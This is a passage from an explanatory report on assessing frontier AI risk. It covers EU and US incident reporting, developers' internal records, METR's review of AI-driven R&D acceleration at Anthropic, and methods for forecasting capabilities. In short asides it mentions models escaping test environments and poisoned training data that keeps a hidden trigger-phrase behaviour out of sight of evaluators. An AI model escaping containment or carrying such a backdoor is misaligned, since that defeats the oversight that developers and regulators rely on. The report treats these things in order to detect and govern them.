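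Incidents before a model's release may not have to be reported. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports OpenAI's statement that the model chiefly responsible for the breach was a research model it never released. If Küsters's reading is correct, the most capable models could be exempt while they are least understood.

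OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident and filed a report on the German wiki, although nobody had demonstrated measurable harm there. It filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, as the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A researcher who counted only formal reports would miss at least one incident that the AI Office already knew about.

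American state laws set a higher threshold for reporting. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident, and LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes that three of its four categories require actual harm. Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI. SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act and SB 315 allow 72 hours, and both take effect at the start of 2027.

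GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes trying out safe harbours to protect developers that report early and candidly. Without some protection, stricter rules could lead developers to report fewer incidents, and the falling count would look like an improvement in safety. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to make developers less afraid to report.

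The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories don't have to report a near miss on its own, but a developer can use its own near misses to estimate a rate. If it logs 12 escapes from test environments in a year and judges that one in 50 would lead to a serious incident, the estimate is 0.24 serious incidents a year. The one in 50 is a judgement, but reviewers can examine each escape and ask what prevented the harm. They can't do this with a three-year record that contains no cases.

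## Using what the developer knows about itself

Besides near misses, a developer's own records provide evidence of how much computing power it plans to use, which tasks its staff hand to AI, who can copy its models' weights, and whether employees report problems. Outsiders can rarely observe any of this, and testing the model doesn't reveal it.

### Organisational facts that affect risk

| What the developer knows | How it affects risk |
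|---|---|
| Planned training runs and computing power | How soon a more dangerous model could arrive |
| Internal use of AI in research | Whether progress is speeding up; what a misbehaving model could damage inside the company |
| Staff numbers and access | Whether enough people work on safety; how many could misuse or leak a model |
| Security | The chance that someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards |
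| Contents of the training data | Whether the model might have hidden behaviour or inflated test scores |
| Whether staff feel able to raise concerns | How quickly managers hear about problems that tests miss |

Suppose 400 employees can copy a model's weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking them or having their login details stolen. The chance of at least one such incident is then about 4% a year. Restricting access to 40 people would cut it to about 0.4% without changing the model's test scores.

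The Code requires signatories to protect their models against theft. But Commitment 6, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, exempts a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief could download something better. The open-weight lag therefore also determines how long this duty lasts.

Developers can be wrong about their own safeguards. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, for eleven months. Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. Tests of the model without its filters would not have found the gap.

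A developer can review its training data for material that could make test results misleading. If the data contain the test questions, the model may score well from memory. If someone has planted poisoned documents, the model may behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase, which evaluators are unlikely to type by chance.

Reading a random sample will seldom uncover poisoning. If an attacker planted 250 documents among a billion, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.25% chance of seeing any of them. The reviewer will learn more by checking where the data came from and who could have edited it, and by searching for repeated odd phrases and the exact wording of test questions. The reviewer should also note whether the developer filtered out dangerous topics. Filtering could explain a low score on a weapons test, and further training might restore the missing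 knowledge.

### What the Code asks signatories to disclose

A Model Report must cover the signatory's plans as well as its current model. Signatories outline the techniques and resources, including other AI models, that they intend to use to develop the model further over the next six months. They also describe how later versions may differ and which new safeguards they intend to add. A recital acknowledges that such plans may change, so a signatory that changes its plans has not necessarily misreported them.

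These descriptions can be high-level, so they may be vague. The AI Office would learn almost nothing from "We will continue to scale up training," but it could use "The next run will start in March and use about four times as much computing power" to help estimate when a stronger model might arrive.

Signatories must also report discoveries that could change the risks of other developers' models:

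- scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used in training) that suggest new ways to improve capabilities
- new architectures that make models much more capable or efficient
- changes that affect how well safeguards work, for instance if people can no longer easily read a model's reasoning
- techniques that make it easier to train a model across many separate sites.

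The last of these could weaken forecasts based on large data centres, because a developer might no longer need one.

Commitment 8 covers who in the company is responsible for the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that signatories must describe in their safety frameworks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For cyber risk, a board committee might oversee the work while the head of research owns the risk. A risk officer outside the research team would support and monitor that work, and auditors would check whether the process was adequate. The people responsible also need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

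The Code's signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. Other signs are reporting channels that people use and managers act on, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against people who go to the authorities. These signs aren't on the list of contents for a Model Report, so the AI Office may have to ask for them.

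Staff surveys and counts of internal reports are easy to misread. If 90% of 500 employees are comfortable raising concerns, the other 50 could include most of the team that tests for dangerous capabilities. A year without internal reports might mean that nobody had a concern or that people were afraid to raise one. Splitting the survey results by team would help to distinguish the two, provided the teams are large enough to keep answers anonymous.

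### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's internal use of AI has received unusually close outside scrutiny. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

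*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which included training metrics, the computing power used for different kinds of training, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

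METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general index from Epoch AI. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

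The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

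Data on unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. METR also knew when each model had become available to most Anthropic staff, so it could place models the company never released on the same timeline.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause.

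Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need compute to run experiments, and that a company has good reason to buy more of it once AI makes its researchers more productive. The argument uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour and the company expands research compute by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. Someone could still credit AI with the whole gain if Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made it more useful. But the distinction matters for a forecast because a chip shortage could slow the compute-driven part even if the AI kept improving.

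METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, which said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's private account was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97.

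In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

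The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either figure. It mattered because, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains, Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and on 10 November it wrote in an amended filing that it had done so. A developer this close to a limit should publish its range of estimates and the probability that it has already passed the limit.

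### Why measures of acceleration disagree

Anthropic's code output suggests a much larger speed-up than METR estimated. Kwa (2026), by a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, starts from Anthropic's statement that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

| Evidence | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged at Anthropic, spring 2026 | 8 times as much per person | Volume of code |
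| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times (median) | Staff's own estimates of their output |
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | About 12 times | How much faster staff felt with the best internal model |
| Kwa's estimate from the code figure | About 2.5 times | Each researcher's total output, counting only help from coding agents |
| METR's controlled trial, early 2025 | About 20% slower | Time that open-source developers needed for a task |
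| Anthropic's capability index, since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Rate of improvement in benchmark scores |

Several of these figures can be true at once because they measure different things. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In a standard economic model (the Cobb-Douglas production function), eight times as much code then makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, overall progress would then be 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast if compute stays the same. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

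Lines of code may also overstate useful work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same work, which is Kwa's rough central figure, the real increase in output is about 4.4 times, and the estimated multiplier on researcher productivity falls to around 2. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level within about six months, when AI already wrote most of the code.

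The share of code written by AI is even less informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's products. If coding used to take half of a project's time, AI that did all of it instantly would only double the project's speed. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it will stop rising even if models keep improving.

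Survey answers depend heavily on how staff interpret the question. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI users published in May. If someone uses AI to build a chart tool in one hour instead of 20, but the tool is worth only two hours of ordinary work, AI made the task 20 times faster but only doubled the value of the person's hour.

METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. The October polls were even less formal, because staff voted with emoji reactions in Slack.

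Controlled trials don't rely on people's impressions. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The models were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the result is now more useful as a warning about self-reports than as an estimate of productivity.

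Repeating the trial became difficult as AI improved. METR (2026) found that its follow-up missed some tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the most active AI users. It also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. METR therefore considers its new estimate a probable lower bound.

The October polls are the hardest result to reconcile with the others. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers 12 times as productive would make progress almost four times as fast, about twice the rate METR estimated. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't contribute to the assessment, argues that the figures may still be compatible.

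Overall capability depends on better methods and on training compute. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve at more than twice their old rate to double the overall rate of progress, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, so if the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New discoveries also get harder after a period of rapid progress, which brings Cotra's estimate of the labour speedup to about ten times.

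The squaring makes this estimate very sensitive to its starting value. If Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of only 1.3, Cotra's assumptions imply that labour sped up by a factor of roughly 2.1 to 2.6 before the allowance for harder discoveries. The poll results would then be much too high. Because the calculation is rough and the polls were emoji votes, their agreement only weakly confirms either.

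To forecast when the next dangerous model will arrive, a developer should give most weight to growth in capabilities, which it can measure directly. Productivity figures are more useful for judging why the pace has changed and whether it will last. The capability index has its own weaknesses, because benchmarks contain tasks with clear answers and models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's.

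### Conflicts of interest and outside assessors

A developer has reasons to present these facts selectively. It may want investors to see rapid progress and regulators to see low risk. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's assessment took place while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even an honest developer may interpret ambiguous data in the way that lets it continue development.

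One remedy is to have outsiders review a developer's published claims. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the evidence was private, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out.

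Short tests before release provide less insight into the organisation. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to the model for its capability tests. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final version. The summary did not verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also accepted a joint assessment in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

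Embedded assessors, who work inside a company for longer periods, can follow up on what they find. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

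OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the developer releases a new model in the meantime.

In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers can't check how METR interpreted the missing evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder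 to check.

The assessors' independence also has limits. Donors fund METR, which takes no payment from developers, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also depended on Anthropic's cooperation, so it could report but not reverse Anthropic's decision midway through the project to drop a planned check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

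A developer could show a regulator more than it shows the public. The AI Office can demand documents, and the AI Act requires it to protect confidential business information. Anthropic says it made the redactions because rivals might learn from the details. That is therefore a much weaker reason to withhold them from the Office.

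## Forecasting capabilities from trends

A developer's own records describe its current models and its plans. Safeguards can take months to build, so the developer also has to estimate when a future model will reach the next risk tier. The usual method is to extend a trend in measured capability.

### From a trend to a date

An extrapolation has four steps:

1. Choose an indicator, a number that has tracked capability for several years and still has room to rise.
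2. Fit a trend to the best score at each date. This is usually a straight line, or a straight line through the logarithms if the indicator grows by a constant factor.
3. State the uncertainty, both about where the line is now and about how steep it is.
4. Decide which value of the indicator corresponds to the tier, and calculate when the line will reach it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, can serve as an example. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 on 9 November 2026, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose a developer judges that its next tier corresponds to a score of 185 (a value invented for this example). If I is the current score, K the threshold and g the growth per year, the time to the crossing is:

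T = (K − I) / g = (185 − 174) / 14 ≈ 0.79 years, or 9.4 months

That would be late August 2027. If growth doubles to 28 points a year, the crossing comes after 4.7 months, at the end of March.

Individual models also land above or below the line. If they typically miss it by 2 points, the date moves by about 1.7 months (2/14 of a year), however far away the threshold is. An error in the growth rate does more damage the further ahead the developer looks:

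| Threshold | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year | Effect of 2 points of scatter, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 9.4 months | 4.7 months | ±1.7 months |
| 216 | 36 months | 18 months | ±1.7 months |

A record-setting model is likely to be above the trend line, so its score may be a poor starting point. If 174 is 3 points above the trend and later models return to the trend, the calculation should start from 171, and the crossing is 12 months away.

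Averaging the scenarios can hide how soon the new safeguards might be needed. If the developer gives the slower rate a 60% chance and the faster one 40%, the average time is 7.5 months, which matches neither scenario. It is more useful to know that there is a 40% chance of needing the safeguards by the end of March.

Developers also have to update the forecast often enough. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, suggests that every three to six months they give an outside auditor new estimates of when their models will reach the thresholds. At the faster rate in the example, a developer that updated its forecast every six months could have a model pass the threshold between updates.

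### Computing power, algorithms, data and energy

A trend in scores does not explain why the scores are rising. The four inputs named in Measure 3.1 help to explain it.

Computing power is the easiest trend to follow. Longterm Wiki, an online reference that summarises Epoch AI's research, puts the growth in computing power for training at 4.4-fold a year and warns that this may be unsustainable. The computing capacity that the whole industry adds has grown only about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training run used 5% of the world's capacity today and both rates continued, the largest run would need all of that capacity in about five years, so growth in training runs would have to slow well before then.

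Algorithmic efficiency is harder to observe because researchers have to infer it from how much computing power different models needed to reach the same result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. The companies have more recent internal estimates, but Anthropic redacted its own.

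Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in "effective compute", here about 12-fold a year. METR's template calls for a full round of capability tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold since the last one. At this rate, a round is due every six or seven months. A developer that counted only its chips would wait about 11 months between rounds.

Longterm Wiki estimates the stock of high-quality training text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that it will become a constraint between 2026 and 2032. A developer that trained on 30 trillion tokens this year and doubled the amount every year would reach the limit in a little over three years. The limit applies to human-written text. It matters less for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, so a shortage of text would not necessarily stop progress in programming or mathematics.

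The same source projects that energy will become a constraint in the 2030s. If training compute grows 4.4-fold a year and the work chips do per unit of energy grows 1.4-fold, power demand grows about 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, the successor to a run that needs 100 megawatts today would need about a gigawatt in two years. Permits and grid connections for a site that size take long enough that a developer can usually foresee a delay.

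Before 2025, many forecasts started from such inputs. The best-known tools were scaling laws, such as the one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. These laws predicted the error well, but a lower error does not show which tasks a model can do. In 2024 Owen found that computing power predicted average performance across a large set of benchmark tasks but not performance on individual ones. Most developers have also stopped publishing how much computing power they use. A developer can still fit scaling laws to its own models, as METR's template recommends, but outsiders now mostly extrapolate from scores and release dates.

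### METR's time horizon

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks took people from about a second to 30 hours. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

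METR had professionals attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then tried each task about eight times. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

In this formula, p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%, because the exponent is then zero.

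Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were about a fifth of their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a 10-hour horizon would succeed at 88% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 36% of 20-hour tasks.

METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. In 2025 it found that the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), or grew by a factor of about 3.4 a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found faster growth among recent models. For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 131 days (107 to 161), a factor of about 7 a year. For those released since 2024, it doubled every 89 days, a factor of about 17 a year.

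METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the measure is based on how long tasks take people, so it does not show how long a model can work unattended, though it is often read that way. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. A model also does not have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

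Models are also compared with people new to the project. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes an experienced employee one hour may therefore count as a 5- to 18-hour task.

The relevant success rate depends on the risk scenario. An attacker who can easily retry might be satisfied with 10%, but one with a single chance needs a much higher rate. METR's curve becomes unreliable at these extremes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a different curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. For a model with a 10-hour horizon, this curve gives a 10% chance of success at 33 hours, while METR's curve, with the β above, gives the same chance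 at 128 hours.

The time horizon of any one model is uncertain. METR (2026) tested its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by altering the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too flat, which raised the original estimate. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate to just over 7 hours, because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few of them.

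The growth rate is less sensitive to measurement error than the individual horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all horizons are wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. The check could not cover the bias that would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

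To see what this means for a date, suppose a developer wants to know when models will reach 167 hours, a month of human work. From Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, that takes 3.8 doublings:

| Doubling time | Date for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 |
| 207 days | April 2028 |

Starting from 7 hours instead of 12 makes the forecast date about three months later at the middle doubling time, while the choice of doubling time moves it by 15 months.

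A constant doubling time also doesn't mean that ability grows at a constant rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Estimated difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

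Models crossed that easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. Part of the fast growth in those years may therefore reflect the choice of tasks. But growth did not slow in the following year, when the horizon rose from one hour to 12, doubling about every 100 days.

### Composite indices

A single benchmark is informative for only a few years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. An index stays informative for longer by linking many benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model.

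The statistical method comes from educational testing, where it puts pupils who sat different exams on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and a sets how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The program estimates every model's ability and every question's difficulty together. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 180 and an a of 0.1, a model with an ability of 174 would score 35%. On an older benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and the same a, that model would score 97% and a model with an ability of 185 would score 99%, so the older benchmark would barely distinguish them.

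Index points have no natural unit. Epoch AI scaled the mathematical index to match its general one by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 11 points in the threshold example are therefore a little more than half the distance between those two models. An 11-point step at the top of the scale may not make as much practical difference as one lower down.

An index also covers only what its benchmarks test, and its average can hide differences between a model's capabilities. If a new model improves greatly at hacking but not at biology, its overall score may rise only modestly. For a cyber tier, a developer would do better with an index built from cyber benchmarks, even if fewer tests make it noisier. The developer should also record the version of any index it uses, because a forecast that mixes scores from before and after a change in method could show a jump that never happened.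 For example, Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page lists a change to a Bayesian model in November 2026, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

### Forecasting in two steps

A developer sometimes needs a forecast for one particular benchmark, perhaps because its risk model uses that score. Extending a straight line through past scores works badly because scores can't exceed 100%. A two-step forecast first predicts general capability and then converts it into a score with an S-shaped curve. The table applies both methods to the invented benchmark above, with the index rising by 14 points a year:

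| Date | Index | Two-step forecast | Straight line through the first two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 160 | 12% | 12% |
| Late 2026 | 174 | 35% | 35% |
| Late 2027 | 188 | 69% | 59% |
| Late 2028 | 202 | 90% | 82% |
| Late 2029 | 216 | 97% | 106% |

A linear extrapolation underestimates progress when benchmark scores are rising fastest, which is when a warning would be most useful, and it eventually predicts scores above the maximum.

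Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared one-step and two-step methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They tried two measures of general capability: the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, and the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In the two-step method, they fitted a straight line to predict the general measure from release date, using only the best model at each date, and an S-curve to predict the benchmark score from the general measure, using all models. The second fit therefore used much more data than a direct forecast of frontier scores would have.

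To test the methods, they fitted them to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. The figures below are typical errors in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The extra step helped in three of the four cases but hurt when the forecast went from training compute to Elo. Pimpale and colleagues chose the route from release date through Elo because release dates and Elo scores were public for almost all leading models. The test covered only 38 models, and some of its windows were as short as two months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

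Published forecasts from February 2025 show how wide a realistic interval can be. The expected date for a 90% score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The expected date for models to match human experts on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, was also December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

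The forecasts also depended on how much effort went into getting the best performance out of a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with a simple set of tools and 62% with the best public set-up. The forecast date for reaching 90% was January 2028 with the simple set-up and March 2026 with the best ones. A developer forecasting misuse should assume the set-up that a capable attacker would build, so the earlier date is usually the relevant one.

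### How extrapolations fail

Trend forecasts fail most simply when the indicator stops working. METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and just five of those had measured human completion times. If a model passes nearly all the tasks, its time horizon could be 20 hours or 200.

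METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But new tasks can also change the trend. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

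A trend can also change suddenly. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted scores up to six months ahead. On three measures, including its general index and METR's horizon, progress had sped up. The best fit had separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. A single line fitted shortly before these models appeared in 2024 would have given forecast dates that were too late, and there was no sign of the coming change in the earlier scores.

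The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on these conditions. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it appears.

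Forecasters can often find a trend that supports a preferred conclusion because they have so many measures and starting dates to choose from. Estimates of the doubling time for time horizons alone range from 89 to 207 days, and Kwa and colleagues got about 70 days when they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

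Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the trend. METR drew Anthropic's recent progress as a steeper line of about 29 index points a year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the same data as a one-off jump with Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, or about 25 points a year. Closing an 11-point gap would take 4.6 months at METR's rate and 5.3 months at dprkay's. The difference hardly affects the forecast for a tier that close, but it would matter for one several years away.

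One safeguard is to write down the indicator, start date and curve type before calculating the crossing date, then report the dates that two or three other reasonable choices would give. The forecaster can also set aside the latest six months of data, fit the curve to the rest and check the prediction against those six months, as Epoch AI did.

Extrapolating a trend doesn't help if the indicator has little to do with the danger. *AI and Biological Risk*, an essay written after GPT-5's release in August 2025, starts from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and a doubling time of about four months, which gives an eight-hour horizon around April 2026. Reaching 80% reliability on tasks of that length takes two more doublings, until about December 2026. The essay then supposes that a model at that level could help experts develop new biological weapons, and puts the median date for this in late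 2026.

The arithmetic is correct, but the last step assumes that software tasks and weapons research become feasible at the same time. The essay calls time horizons "at best very weak proxies" for biological risk, and the laboratory trial with novices also showed that test scores can be only loosely related to practical success. A developer could instead look for a closer proxy, such as the rate at which models solve planning problems that novices failed, and extend that trend. The forecast would have a wider interval because there would be fewer data points, but it would relate more directly to weapons research.

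Even within software and research, models can perform much better on benchmarks than at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

These extrapolated horizons are not METR's measurements, and part of the gap may come from measuring human time differently. If the companies count the time an experienced employee would need, the difference between insiders' and contractors' times could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Still, a factor of 33 is five doublings, which would take almost two years at 131 days each. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied,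 in which case the delay would keep growing. Attackers' work may resemble either setting, since finding a flaw in published code is close to a benchmark task and staying hidden in a company's network for weeks is closer to ordinary, messy work.

### Acceleration or bottlenecks

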